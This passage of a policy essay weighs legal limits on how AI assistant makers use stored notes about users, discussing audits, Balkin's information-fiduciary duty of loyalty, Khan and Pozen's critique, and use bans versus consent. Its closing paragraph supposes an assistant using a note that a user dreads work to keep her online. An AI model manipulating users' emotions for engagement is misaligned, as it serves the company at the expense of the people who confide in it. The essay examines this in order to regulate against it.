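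Such an audit wouldn't reveal whether the company used a stored note or searched the old chats, which matters if the law forbids only the use of stored notes. If the law banned selecting advertisements by emotional state, whatever the source, the audit's result would be enough to establish a violation. Auditors could test pricing the same way. Training and internal research have no immediate effect on users, so an inspector would need access logs and experiment records, or an employee willing to talk, to detect violations there.

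### A duty of loyalty

No list of forbidden uses will cover everything a company might invent. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a broader approach in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argues that some online companies resemble *fiduciaries*, such as doctors and lawyers, who must act in the interests of people who depend on them. The resemblance is that people have to trust these companies with sensitive information and can't easily check what they do with it. Balkin concludes that the companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's.

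The comparison suits an assistant better than it suits most websites, because Petra tells the assistant things she might tell a doctor and it answers with personal advice. A duty of loyalty would forbid the loan advertisement and the higher fare even if no legislator had foreseen them. In the 23andMe case, the bankruptcy court also considered a recommendation for a fiduciary duty.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen rejected Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They point out that directors of American companies already owe duties to their shareholders. If a company earns money by collecting data and holding people's attention for advertisers, its shareholders gain from the conduct that loyalty to users would forbid. They argue that a duty weak enough to leave that business intact would achieve little and might distract lawmakers from stronger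 measures, such as breaking companies up or banning certain business models.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to shareholders don't excuse a company from obeying the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That answers the point about company law but only partly answers the one about incentives. A company would still profit from breaches nobody noticed, and "loyalty" is vague enough for its lawyers to defend many practices.

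Khan and Pozen's criticism applies less to an assistant funded by subscriptions, whose maker can profit by serving the user. They are probably right that a general duty of loyalty would be too weak on its own for an assistant funded by advertising. Lawmakers could ban the worst uses by name and apply the duty to the rest.

### Compared with consent and deletion

A use limitation protects people who never change a setting. It would apply to a user who clicked "agree" without much thought, and to Petra's partner, whom nobody asked for consent. It also limits how a note can be used in the weeks before it expires. And it lets a user keep a record she finds helpful without accepting every other use a company might make of it.

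But a ban on certain uses relies on the company, or its successor, to keep obeying it after the data has been collected. Hackers who steal the notes will ignore it. The ban is also hard to apply when a reply could serve either of two purposes. If Petra says goodnight and her assistant answers, "Before you go, how are you feeling about tomorrow?", it may be using a stored note that she dreads work to comfort her or to keep her online. The note, the model and the words would be the same in either case. To tell which it was, an inspector would have to look at thousands of such replies and at what the company rewarded the model for.
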